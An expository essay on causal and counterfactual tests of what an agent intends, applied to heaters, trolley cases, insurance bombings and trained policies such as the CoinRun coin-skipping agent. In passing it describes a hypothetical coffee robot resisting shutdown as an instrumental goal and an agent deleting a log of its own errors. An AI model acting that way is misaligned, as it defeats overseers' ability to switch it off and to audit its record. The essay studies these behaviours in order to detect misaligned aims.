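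In the simple room, the temperature is T = W + H. In bad weather, W = 0, so the room is warm exactly when the heater is on. The guarantee test replaces the equation for T with T = 1, and the severing test replaces it with T = W.

| Policy | Ordinary day | Room warm anyway | Heater no longer warms the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-follower: heater on whenever the weather is bad | On | On | On |
| Thermometer rule: heater on whenever the room would otherwise be cold | On | Off | On |
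| Warmth-seeker: heater on whenever the extra warmth is worth the cost | On | Off | Off |

The cue-follower looks only at the weather, which neither test changes. The thermometer rule switches the heater off when the room is warm anyway, but when the heater stops working the room is still cold, so the rule keeps it on. The warmth-seeker runs the heater if

v × [P(warm | do(H = 1)) − P(warm | do(H = 0))] > c,

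where v is the value of warmth and c is the cost of running the heater. On an ordinary cold day, the difference in brackets is 1. In the guarantee test it is 1 − 1 = 0, and in the severing test it is 0 − 0 = 0. The warmth-seeker therefore turns the heater off in both tests.

This result holds only if the warmth-seeker knows that the room or the heater has changed. Otherwise it will go on using the old probabilities. There must also be a penalty for running the heater. If c = 0, running a useless heater is no worse than turning it off, and the warmth-seeker might leave it on.

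Only the severing test distinguishes the thermometer rule from the warmth-seeker, which matches the earlier distinction between responding to a need and responding to consequences. The guarantee test is still useful for checking whether a policy that keeps a useless heater on responds to the temperature at all.

Ward and colleagues apply the guarantee test to a real policy trained on CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it in front of the agent, the agent still ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin, or at least that the coin wasn't enough of a reason by itself. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route. The test doesn't show whether the first agent was aiming for the end of the level or was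 a cue-follower that ran to the right.

### The same tests on animals and people

Psychologists used similar tests on animals long before anyone applied them to trained policies. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment, in which the experimenter teaches an animal to press a lever for food and then starts delivering the food whether or not the animal presses. Animals then press less often, which suggests that they had been pressing because doing so produced food. Psychologists call this procedure contingency degradation, and it works much like the guarantee test.

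The alternative explanation is habit, a response that a familiar situation triggers regardless of its consequences. An animal that presses the lever out of habit is what we call a cue-follower here. Researchers had long thought that enough practice would turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues tested this on people in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025).

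Their participants saw a shape on a screen and could press a key to earn coins. During training, pressing earned coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, pressing still earned coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing now earned them with probability 0.9. This goes further than a guarantee, because pressing lowered the chance of earning coins by 0.3.

In the first experiment, participants trained four times as much with one shape as with another. When the rewards changed, their response rate fell from 0.90 to 0.38 for the more familiar shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other, so the extra practice made no clear difference. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra practice. However, participants' answers varied widely when Molinero and colleagues asked whether pressing had produced or prevented the reward, so some had noticed the change better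 than others. Someone who kept pressing might have done so out of habit, or because they hadn't realised that pressing no longer earned the reward.

Experimenters can also change how much the subject wants the effect, without changing the effect or its link to the action. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before one test they could drink that flavour for 45 minutes, and before another they could drink a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had been working for. They were equally full in both tests, so the difference suggests that they had been pressing to get that particular drink.

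The equivalent for the heater is to give the occupant a thick coat. An occupant who wants to stay warm may then leave the heater off, but a thermometer rule will keep it on, because the room is just as cold.

### Which way the action changes

So far we have looked for effects that make the agent *stop* when we remove them. An effect can also matter to an agent that would rather avoid it. To see the difference, we can extend the warmth-seeker's formula to all the effects of an action. The appeal of acting is

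v₁Δ₁ + v₂Δ₂ + v₃Δ₃ + …,

where vᵢ is how much the agent values effect i, and Δᵢ is how much the action raises the probability of that effect. For an aim v is positive, for an accepted cost it is negative, and for an effect the agent doesn't care about it is zero. Cutting the link to an effect makes its Δ zero. So does guaranteeing the effect, because it then happens whether or not the agent acts.

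| What the effect is to the agent | Rate of action when the action no longer produces the effect | Rate of action when the effect happens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Falls | Falls |
| Accepted cost | Rises | Rises |
| Neither | Stays the same | Stays the same |

For example, suppose that in bad weather the heater raises the chance of a warm room from 0.1 to 0.7, as in the earlier table of probabilities. A day's electricity costs £1. The occupant values a warm room at v, which varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £4. The occupant heats the room when 0.6v > £1, so when v is above about £1.67, which happens on 58% of bad days.

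If we send the hot air outside, the rate of heater use falls to 0, because warmth is the aim. If the landlord switches to a flat fee, so that running the heater costs nothing extra, the rate rises to 100%, because the bill was a cost the occupant accepted. If we muffle the heater's hum, which the occupant is indifferent to, the rate stays at 58%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes two standard cases in the ethics of war that the same reasoning can separate. A "terror bomber" kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. A "tactical bomber" attacks a military target, foreseeing that civilians will die. If the bombs could no longer harm civilians, the terror bomber would lose the reason for the attack. A tactical bomber who regretted the deaths would be more willing to go ahead.

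The table also shows what was wrong with the simulated smoker, which never smoked when its pleasure was set to 0 and always smoked when it was set to 2. An agent that smoked for pleasure would have smoked less in both cases. When the rate falls at one setting and rises at the other, the agent is responding to the level of the effect, not to what its action contributes to it.

An experimenter can miss a change if the agent already acts all the time. An occupant who heats on every bad day can't heat more often under a flat rate, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that they don't care about the bill. To avoid this, the experimenter can first make the action less attractive, for example by raising the price of electricity, until the occupant heats on only some bad days. The occupant can then heat either more or less often when the experimenter changes the effect on the bill.

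### Acting because of an effect

Philosophers use a similar test for human intentions. In *Intention and Genocide*, Kamm (2025) calls it the Counterfactual Test and asks whether the agent would have *some* reason not to act, or to switch to another action that produces the effect, if the original action didn't produce it. If so, the agent intended the effect. Kamm points out that an agent may have this reason and carry on anyway, because other reasons for acting remain. So an agent that carries on after we remove an effect may still have been aiming at it.

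Offering a substitute helps with this problem. In one of Kamm's examples, a state plans to bomb enemy combatants, expecting to harm some civilians, and then learns that the civilians will escape unharmed. If this gives the state a reason to switch to a target of equal military value where civilians will be harmed, then it intended the harm, because military reasons can't explain the switch.

Kamm also argues that the test can indicate an intention where there is none. Suppose a state bombs a military facility and also kills civilians, whose community is then too deep in grief to rebuild the facility quickly. Bombing the facility would be pointless if it were rebuilt at once, so the state would call off the attack if it knew that no civilians would die. By the Counterfactual Test, the state therefore intends the deaths. Kamm thinks this is wrong, since the state bombs *because* the civilians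 will die but not *in order to* kill them.

Kamm offers a further test to support this verdict, which is easy to doubt because the state relies on the deaths to keep the facility out of use, making them look like a means. Suppose the bombs destroy the facility and, unexpectedly, no civilians die. Would the state now do something more to kill them, if it were easy, safe and impossible to detect? If not, then in Kamm's view it had not intended their deaths.

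We could apply both of Kamm's ideas to the agent that frees disk space by deleting a log of its own errors. First, we could let it choose between deleting the log and deleting an equally large file that nobody needs. If it consistently deletes the log, and we have ruled out a difference in effort, the aim of freeing space can't fully explain its choice.

Second, after the agent has deleted the log, we could let it find a copy that is easy to delete on another server with plenty of free space. An agent that wanted to get rid of the record would delete the copy too, but one that only wanted space would have no reason to.

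## Several reasons, means to an end and accepted costs

Testing one effect at a time can miss an agent's aims when it has several. Suppose a donation costs the donor 5 and brings her three benefits worth 4 each: it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her tax. It also gets her a newsletter she values at 0. (Ward and colleagues tell this story without the numbers.) Giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7 and keeping the money is worth 0, so she gives.

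| What happens whether or not she gives | Value of giving | Value of keeping the money | Does she give? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the effects | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| The newsletter | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| Any one benefit | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Any two benefits | 7 | 8 | No |

An experimenter who guaranteed the benefits one at a time would see her give every time, and might conclude that she wanted none of them. The severing test has the same problem. If the donation no longer brought one of the benefits, giving would still be worth 8 − 5 = 3, and she would stop only if it no longer brought two of them.

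The remedy is to test effects in sets. A set is minimal if guaranteeing all the effects in it would remove the agent's reason to act, but guaranteeing only some of them would not. An effect is an aim if it belongs to at least one minimal set. The donor's minimal sets are the three pairs of benefits, so all three benefits are aims. The newsletter belongs to none of them, because adding it to a set of guaranteed effects never changes what she does.

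With k effects there are 2^k − 1 sets to test, so the donation, with four effects, has 15. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, conjecture that the general problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. It becomes manageable if the agent acts for only a few effects. Ward and colleagues consider checking every minimal set infeasible in practice, and they fixed single outcomes when they tried their definition on a game-playing agent and on GPT-4.

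An experimenter who controls the cost of the donation can use four tests instead of 15. If the cost rises from 5 to 9, giving is worth only 3. Guaranteeing any one benefit then makes keeping the money worth 4, so she stops giving, while guaranteeing the newsletter still changes nothing. This assumes that the values of the effects add together and that she wants the same things at the higher cost.

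The minimal-set rule also excludes some effects that the agent likes from her aims. Suppose a donation costs 2, does good worth 10 to the donor and saves her 1 in tax. If the good were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would keep her money, since keeping it would be worth 10 and giving would be worth 9. The tax saving belongs to no minimal set, so it counts as a side effect. That seems reasonable, and the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, allows for side effects that an agent "expects and might want" without acting to bring them about. If the donation cost only 0.5, however, the tax saving alone would be reason enough to give, and it would count as an aim under the rule.

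### Trolleys and influence diagrams

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) defined intention by a minimal set before either of these papers. It uses an influence diagram, a causal graph with rectangles for decisions, circles for ordinary variables and diamonds for utilities, the amounts the agent gains or loses. The method first finds the best policy, then defines the intention as a smallest set of nodes whose removal would change that policy.

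Compagno and Zennaro object that a variable for the intention would create a loop. This objection doesn't apply to influence diagrams, because no arrow leads from the utility back to the decision.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues apply their definition to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If we remove the man from the diagram, the best policy is still to throw the switch, so his death is a side effect. If we remove the five, there is no reason to throw it.

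In a variant, the side track loops back to the main track before reaching the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Throwing the switch wouldn't save the five without the collision, so the person who throws it intends the trolley to hit him. They don't intend his death, because the trolley would stop even if he survived.

The definition applies to whole plans as well as to single acts. In another variant, the trolley is heading for one person, the side track has five people on it, and a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track to an empty one. Someone who throws the first switch sends the trolley towards five people, but if they plan to throw the second as well, they intend to save everyone.

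### Compared with what?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner restated the definition for structural causal models. Suppose an agent chose action a when it could have chosen a′. It intended to affect a set of variables O if O is part of a minimal set O* for which

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O* set to the values that a would have given it),

where EU is the agent's expected utility. For the donor, a is giving, a′ is keeping the money, and O* is a pair of benefits.

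The result can depend on which alternative action a′ we choose. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that pays the same and pleases his parents, or no job. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2 and working at −1. If a′ is taking no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If a′ is taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

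Comparing an action with every alternative at once can miss some of the agent's aims. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally, at 1 each, and picks a programme that supports five schools and four clinics. Another programme supports two schools and five clinics. Each programme costs him 1 in overheads, so his choice is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If the five schools were guaranteed, the other programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so he would switch. Guaranteeing the four clinics wouldn't make him switch, so the definition implies that he cared only about schools. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, schools and clinics both count as aims.

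They therefore let the analyst choose the alternatives, and suggest starting from what the agent would do by default or what others would expect of it. Ordinary questions about reasons are also ambiguous about the alternatives, though leaving the choice to the analyst may look arbitrary. Offering the log-deleting agent a useless file of the same size also changed the alternative.

### Outcomes the agent did not bring about

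A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die. To handle such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent who intends to affect a variable intends the best value it thinks the variable could take. They admit that this sounds odd when success is unlikely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize, but we wouldn't normally say that they intend to.

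Ward and colleagues found more serious faults in this addition. In their recommender system example, the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. If that is the best outcome for the system, the 2018 definition implies that the system intends it, even though the system has no influence over whether the user falls asleep. The definition also implies that the system doesn't intend the ordinary viewing its recommendations cause, because that outcome is only second best.

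Their own definition drops the requirement that the outcome be the best. Instead, it guarantees outcomes only in particular settings, where a setting is a complete assignment of values to the background variables. The set of settings must also be minimal, which excludes any where the outcome would have happened anyway. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision was a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model.

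Separating the settings also helps with accepted costs. Suppose electricity for the heater costs 2, and a warm room is worth 5 to the occupant on a cold day but only 1 on a mild day.

| Day | Her choice | Guaranteed effect of that choice | Value of her choice | Value of the alternative | Does she change her mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Heater on | High bill | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 − 2 = −2 | No |
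| Mild | Heater off | Low bill | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Yes |

On the cold day, the high bill is an accepted cost of running the heater. On the mild day, she leaves the heater off *in order to* keep the bill low. She cares about the bill in the same way on both days, but it gives her a reason only for leaving the heater off.

### Means and ends

A means to an end should count as an aim, and it usually does. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, must get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. The robot intends each of these steps because it could leave that step out of its plan if the step were certain to happen anyway. Researchers call such steps instrumental goals. They matter for safety because a robot could acquire the goal of staying switched on without anyone giving it that goal.

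Surprisingly, the definition can sometimes exclude the *end* from what the agent intended. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each and studying itself is worth −1, for a total of 19 if she studies. If the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth only 10, so she would still study. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow from them and not studying would be worth 20. The grades therefore form a minimal set by themselves and the job belongs to no minimal set, so the definition implies that she didn't intend to get a job.

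Ward and colleagues' definition has the same problem because it keeps the minimal-set condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve the problem by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give the student, and assigning the first 10 to it. Accomplishment and job then form a minimal pair, so the job counts as an aim again, even though only the modeller's description of the student has changed.

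The verdict in the loop track case likewise depends on how the case is described. The man's death counts as unintended only if the model has separate variables for hitting him and killing him. If the model combines them into a single variable, so that his death is what stops the trolley, the death becomes a means. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this coarser model is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

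The error log raises the same difficulty. If the graph runs from deletion to a missing log to free space, the agent intends the log to go missing, as a means. If the missing log and the free space are separate effects of the deletion, the agent may not intend the log to go missing. The second graph describes the server better, since a backup could preserve the record while the deletion still freed the disk space. But an agent that had never encountered backups might not distinguish the two effects, and its intention depends on how it represents the situation.

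### What a graph can rule out

Some of this can be read from the arrows alone. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an effect only if the effect lies on a directed path from the decision to the agent's utility:

decision → … → effect → … → utility.

Both halves of the path are necessary, because an agent can't bring about something that its decision doesn't influence, and it has no reason to bring about something that doesn't affect its utility. In their example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance, the graph has an arrow to his utility from the insurance payment but not from Alice's car, so it rules out destroying the car as an aim.

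They also prove a limited converse. For any graph with such a path, there are at least some functions and probabilities under which the agent intends the effect. The proof constructs a model in which each variable on the path passes on the value of the one before it. Other models with the same graph may give the opposite answer. For example, the heater affects the bill and the bill affects the occupant's utility, so the bill lies on such a path, but on a cold day it is an accepted cost. If Bob felt bad about Alice's car, the graph would gain an arrow from the car to his utility and would no longer rule out that he meant to destroy it.

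So a causal graph can rule out an aim but can never establish one. Someone has to add the agent's utility to the graph even to rule out an aim, which means deciding in advance which effects the agent cares about. The graphs for the occupant and the lodger differ only in the arrows into their utilities, which are what we wanted to find out.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the same criterion for instrumental control incentives. An agent has such an incentive if controlling a variable separately from everything else its decision affects would matter to it. The incentive concerns what an optimal agent could gain or lose through the variable, whereas intention concerns the reasons for a choice. A designer can use the shared criterion to check a system before anyone builds it, as with the recommender that earns reward for clicks predicted from users' original opinions.

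### From behaviour to the agent's own model

Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition uses the guarantee test and doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities. It also uses minimal sets, to allow for an agent that acts for several reasons. The agent intends a set of outcomes if they belong to a minimal set and guaranteeing that minimal set would change the agent's policy.

The theorem that equates this with intention in the agent's own model has a short proof, which shows what each of its two conditions contributes. Suppose that guaranteeing some outcomes makes the agent switch from policy A to policy B. The guarantee fixes those outcomes at the values A would have produced anyway, so A is worth as much as before. The first condition is that the agent chooses the best policy after every intervention, so it would switch only if B had become at least as good as A, which is what it means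 to have intended the outcomes.

If the agent did intend these outcomes, B becomes at least as good as A once they are guaranteed. An optimal agent switches to B if B is strictly better, but it might stay with A if the two are equally good, and the observer would then miss the aim. The second condition rules this out by assuming that the agent follows A instead of B only when A is strictly better.

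The observer's causal model also has to match the agent's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and later Ward and colleagues, discuss an old philosophical example about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. An observer whose model used one variable for both the uncle and the pedestrian would wrongly infer that he did.

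Compagno and Zennaro say that for complex systems, where an agent may not know the true causal graph, a model would have to account for what the agent knows and believes. They refer to Halpern and Friedenberg (2025), *Intents in Actions*.

Some researchers avoid having to determine the agent's beliefs by asking about its designers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This is easier to investigate, since designers can explain their choices. But it is a different question, because a trained agent may have aims that its designers never had.

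### The bomb on the insured plane

The owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. He knows that everyone on the plane will die, but says he didn't want to kill them. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) tests the definitions above on this case, which it takes from the Law Commission of England and Wales.

In Ashton's model, the bomb causes an explosion, and the explosion causes both the payout and the deaths. The payout is worth 100 to the owner, and going shopping instead of planting the bomb is worth 1. The deaths are worth a negative amount, say −20, so planting the bomb is worth 80.

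| What happens whether or not he plants the bomb | Value of planting it | Value of going shopping | Does he plant it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the effects | 80 | 1 | Yes |
| The payout | 80 | 101 | No |
| The explosion | 80 | 81 | No |
| The deaths | 80 | −19 | Yes |

The payout is an aim, and so is the explosion, because it is a means to the payout. The deaths are an accepted cost. The calculation gives the same result as the owner's own defence.

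*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) describes a simpler test with the same result, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider its action a failure without it. The owner's plan would still have worked if every passenger had survived the explosion, so the deaths were not intended under this test. If the insurer paid only for crashes in which people died, the deaths would be a means to the payout, and they would be intended under both tests.

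Some formal logics of intention treat outcomes that the agent knows to be equivalent as interchangeable. Under these logics, the owner intended the deaths because he intended the explosion and knew it would kill everyone. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that this principle is too strong. By the same reasoning, anyone who knew that a medicine always made them drowsy would intend to be drowsy whenever they took it to get well.

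Ashton's more technical worry is that filling in the second row of the table requires knowing how much the owner would value a payout without an explosion, an outcome that can't happen in the model. Similarly, inverse reinforcement learning did not determine the value of free space with the log intact. The formal definitions specify which unobserved value we need, but not how to find it.

### When foresight is enough

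The plane's owner can be charged with murder even though the deaths were a side effect. In England and Wales, a jury may infer that he intended them if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that he knew this. Lawyers call this oblique or indirect intent. The Model Penal Code, on which many US states have based their criminal law, has a separate category for people who act "knowingly".

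Ashton's formal version says that an agent obliquely intends a side effect if either of these probabilities, according to the agent's own beliefs, exceeds a threshold C:

P(side effect | do(action)) or P(side effect | do(action), the agent achieves its aim).

The second probability covers cases where the bomb is unreliable. If a bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if the owner gets his payout. He should not escape responsibility just because he built a bad bomb.

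Neither formula contains a utility. Both are effect queries of the kind that the do-calculus handles, so if the agent's beliefs are accurate, a researcher can often estimate them from ordinary data. Estimating the first doesn't require knowing what the agent was aiming at. Causal identification may therefore answer most of the question of whether an AI agent knowingly caused some harm.

Oblique intent covers far too much to define an aim. Ashton points out that it includes the plane's owner not going shopping. It also includes the hum of the heater and the donor's newsletter. Someone has to decide separately which of these effects the agent should answer for. A surgeon who performs a risky operation to save a patient knows that it will also injure them, and the law excuses the surgeon on other grounds.

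Measuring intention by degree doesn't remove the difficulty. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) builds a quantitative measure from the highest and lowest probabilities with which the agent could achieve a goal. But in the plane example, whatever the owner does, the payout and the deaths are equally likely, so any measure that uses only those probabilities must give both the same score.

### Human judgments as an answer key

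To test a definition of intention, we would like cases with known answers, and one way to get them is to ask people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 participants about 11 versions of the trolley problem in which a man called Hank throws the switch. Each track had one, two or five strangers on it, or Hank's brother. For each version, participants said whether Hank threw the switch in order to kill the people on the side track.

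Their model's predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.97. The model combines the definition of intention with assumptions about what people expect others to want, such as a low prior probability that Hank wants to kill anyone. Participants were most likely to say that Hank meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he diverted the trolley towards his brother. This is a reasonable inference, because someone who kills five strangers to save one probably has an unusual motive.

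The result is good evidence about how people attribute intentions, but weaker evidence that the definition is right, because Hank is fictional and there was no independent fact about his intentions to check the answers against. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also set five parameters in the model, although a version with three still reached 0.95.

Judgments about side effects are less reliable still, because people's moral views seem to influence them. In the best-known example, from the philosopher Joshua Knobe, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will make a profit but harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and approves the programme purely for profit. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme will help the environment instead, and he cares just as little, most people say he didn't help it intentionally. His attitude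 to the side effect is the same in both stories, so a definition based on the agent's reasons can't agree with both answers.

Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, trace much of this to the question researchers ask. When participants in two of their six studies could choose among several descriptions of what the agent had done, they rarely called a harmful side effect intentional, and they distinguished causing it "knowingly" from causing it "intentionally". In the other four, judgments followed how much the agent seemed to want the effect. People may well have the right distinction in mind, but a yes-or-no question about whether someone acted intentionally gives them no way to express it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked whether the agent acted *in order to* cause the effect, which is closer to asking what the action was aimed at.

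Better wording helps only if people know enough about the agent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers of an animal can be fairly sure it wants to eat, mate and avoid danger, and can use this to work out what it believes. Observers of a language model are often unsure about both its goals and its beliefs. Human raters who label a model's actions as intended or unintended therefore have to rely on their own assumptions, and a definition that matched their labels perfectly would reproduce those assumptions.

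## Where the assumptions fail for trained policies

The tests so far suit a person using a heater, because people know roughly what a heater does, notice when it stops working and change their behaviour. Training doesn't automatically give a network these abilities. It adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely, and policies that respond to different things can earn the same reward.

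### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known evidence comes from a CoinRun agent that ran past a coin to the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on levels with varied layouts, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a route. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

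After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent could still get past enemies and obstacles. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but pursues something other than what earned reward in training.

Counting coins would have made this hard to see, because an agent can pick up a coin in passing. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

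The agents' behaviour depended on where the coin was placed during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. In another replication, Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent could then find coins anywhere.

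*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few unusual levels may not be enough. In its example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, but it is elsewhere in a share α of the training levels. Suppose the best possible score in a level is at most 1 and the worst is 0. A policy that always goes to the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there and at most 1 when it isn't, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops when a policy is within ε of the best average score, and α ≤ ε, the result may be a policy that ignores the cheese.

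In experiments on three small grid games, ordinary training needed about 10% unusual levels to work in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Other methods tested favour the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese falls short when the cheese has moved, so it trains on more of those levels. The most flexible method worked at every share of unusual levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000, when it could calculate the best possible score exactly. When it had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in one of the games. These methods also require designers who can generate the unusual levels and reward the right behaviour in them.

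The training algorithm can face the same difficulty as an outside observer. If the coin is always at the end of the level, rewards can't favour a policy aimed at the coin over one aimed at reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the policy's aim then depends on what is easier for the network to learn, which may be a simpler feature or something it encounters more often than the reward itself.

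### The agent knows the true causal graph

Compagno and Zennaro make this assumption so that an agent's actions can serve its aims. But what a network learns in training may be false in other situations. In Levine's example, a pizza delivery drone has a map that wrongly marks a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. An observer with a correct map, who assumed that the drone had one too, would conclude that it was aiming to obstruct the road.

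The observer can test this conclusion by correcting the map and seeing whether the drone goes somewhere else. Most trained networks have no map that anyone can edit directly. If the network can make predictions, researchers can check what it predicts each action will do. Otherwise, they can check which effects accompanied the action in training, since the network could not have learned about any others.

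### The action has no causes of its own

A structural final model has no direct arrow from the weather to the heater because Compagno and Zennaro hold that an agent checks the weather only to judge whether it needs to act. This is often true of people with heaters.

A network computes every action from its inputs, and it may learn a direct link from the weather reading to the heater switch more easily than it learns to forecast the room's temperature. If the analyst leaves that link out of the causal model, a policy that responds only to the weather reading will look as if it is regulating the temperature.

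Researchers can check for this by feeding the network a false weather report while giving it an accurate forecast of how warm the room will be without the heater. A policy that seeks warmth then doesn't need the weather report. If the heater setting still changes with the report, the policy responds directly to the weather. Networks are easier to study than people in this respect, because researchers can usually control all of their inputs.

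### No hidden common cause

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) found that such a policy can learn the wrong cause of the expert's behaviour. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023) describes the problem as the policy attending to features that correlate with the expert's actions but don't influence them.

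*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common case, in which the misleading feature is the expert's previous action. Suppose a driver brakes at red lights, and we record what the driver is doing several times a second. If the driver switches between braking and not braking once in every 20 records, a policy that repeats the previous action will be right 95% of the time. But when this policy drives the car, the previous action is its own, so once it is moving, it never brakes.

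The traffic light caused both the driver's previous action and the next one, so it is a hidden common cause if the records leave it out. An observer who only compared the policy's choices with the driver's records would wrongly conclude that the policy, like the driver, was trying to stop at red lights.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by starting the car in many different states, so that the light and the previous action vary independently, and seeing which one the policy follows. In related work, Pfrommer and colleagues vary the starting state to find out which features to hide from the policy during training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influenced the expert, and they demonstrate the method on two simulated control tasks.

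De Haan and colleagues had earlier trained policies on many possible causal graphs and let them act in the environment to find out which graph was right. They saw signs of the problem in natural settings, but tested this solution only in simplified ones.

### The world holds still while the agent acts

Compagno and Zennaro assume that the background stays roughly constant between the agent's decision and the result. But an AI agent may work for hours while people and other programs change its environment and its own earlier actions change what it sees.

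For example, suppose an agent turns on the heater at dawn because the day looks cold, and then the sun comes out. The day's record shows good weather, the heater on and a hot room. Under the earlier table of goals, this one day would rule out the goal of keeping the room exactly warm and would fit the lodger's goal of running up the bill.

The obvious remedy is to record what the agent could observe at each decision and judge the decision by that information. In a simulator, researchers can also pause the environment while the agent chooses. Otherwise, as Compagno and Zennaro accept, the model needs explicit time steps in which the background can change.

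### Every action has some aim

Compagno and Zennaro try to discover an intention by assuming that there is one and then asking which effect it concerns. An observer who rules out effects one at a time may therefore settle on the last one left, even if the action had no aim. A network produces some output at every step, whether or not anything depends on that output.

The Bayesian comparison of agents with devices can also lead to the conclusion that there was no aim. Langosco and colleagues applied it to paths through a small grid world.

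| Path | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal was during training | 0.9999 |
| Follows a memorised route, then gets stuck when the starting point changes | 0.07 |

The method distinguishes a policy that goes competently to the wrong place from one that has lost its competence. But, as with the heater records, it can't show whether the policy in the second row has the old square as its goal or just follows a rule that leads there. Langosco and colleagues add that sensible prior probabilities over goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

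### The chosen variables match what the policy responds to

A CoinRun level ends at a wall, which is also as far right as the agent can go. Describing the agent's goal as "reach the end" therefore combines two possible goals, reaching the wall and moving right. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so the wall was not its destination.

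The same training run also produced a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall. The two components responded to different features of the level, so a single variable for "what the system wants" would have been wrong for at least one of them.

In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. An analyst whose graph had a variable for reaching the line, but none for reaching something yellow, would have concluded that the agent had failed to navigate to the line.

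More tests of this kind can rule out more descriptions, but not all of them, because two features that have so far occurred together might occur separately in a new situation.

### The agent re-optimises after every intervention

Under the definition of Ward and colleagues, behaviour reveals an agent's reasons only if the agent chooses the best policy after every intervention. A person can come close to this by reconsidering, but a network with fixed weights can't, because the same inputs always produce the same action probabilities.

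We can write the network's policy as π(a | o), the probability of action a when it observes o. After an intervention I, the probability of the action is

P(a | I) = Σₒ P(o | I) × π(a | o).

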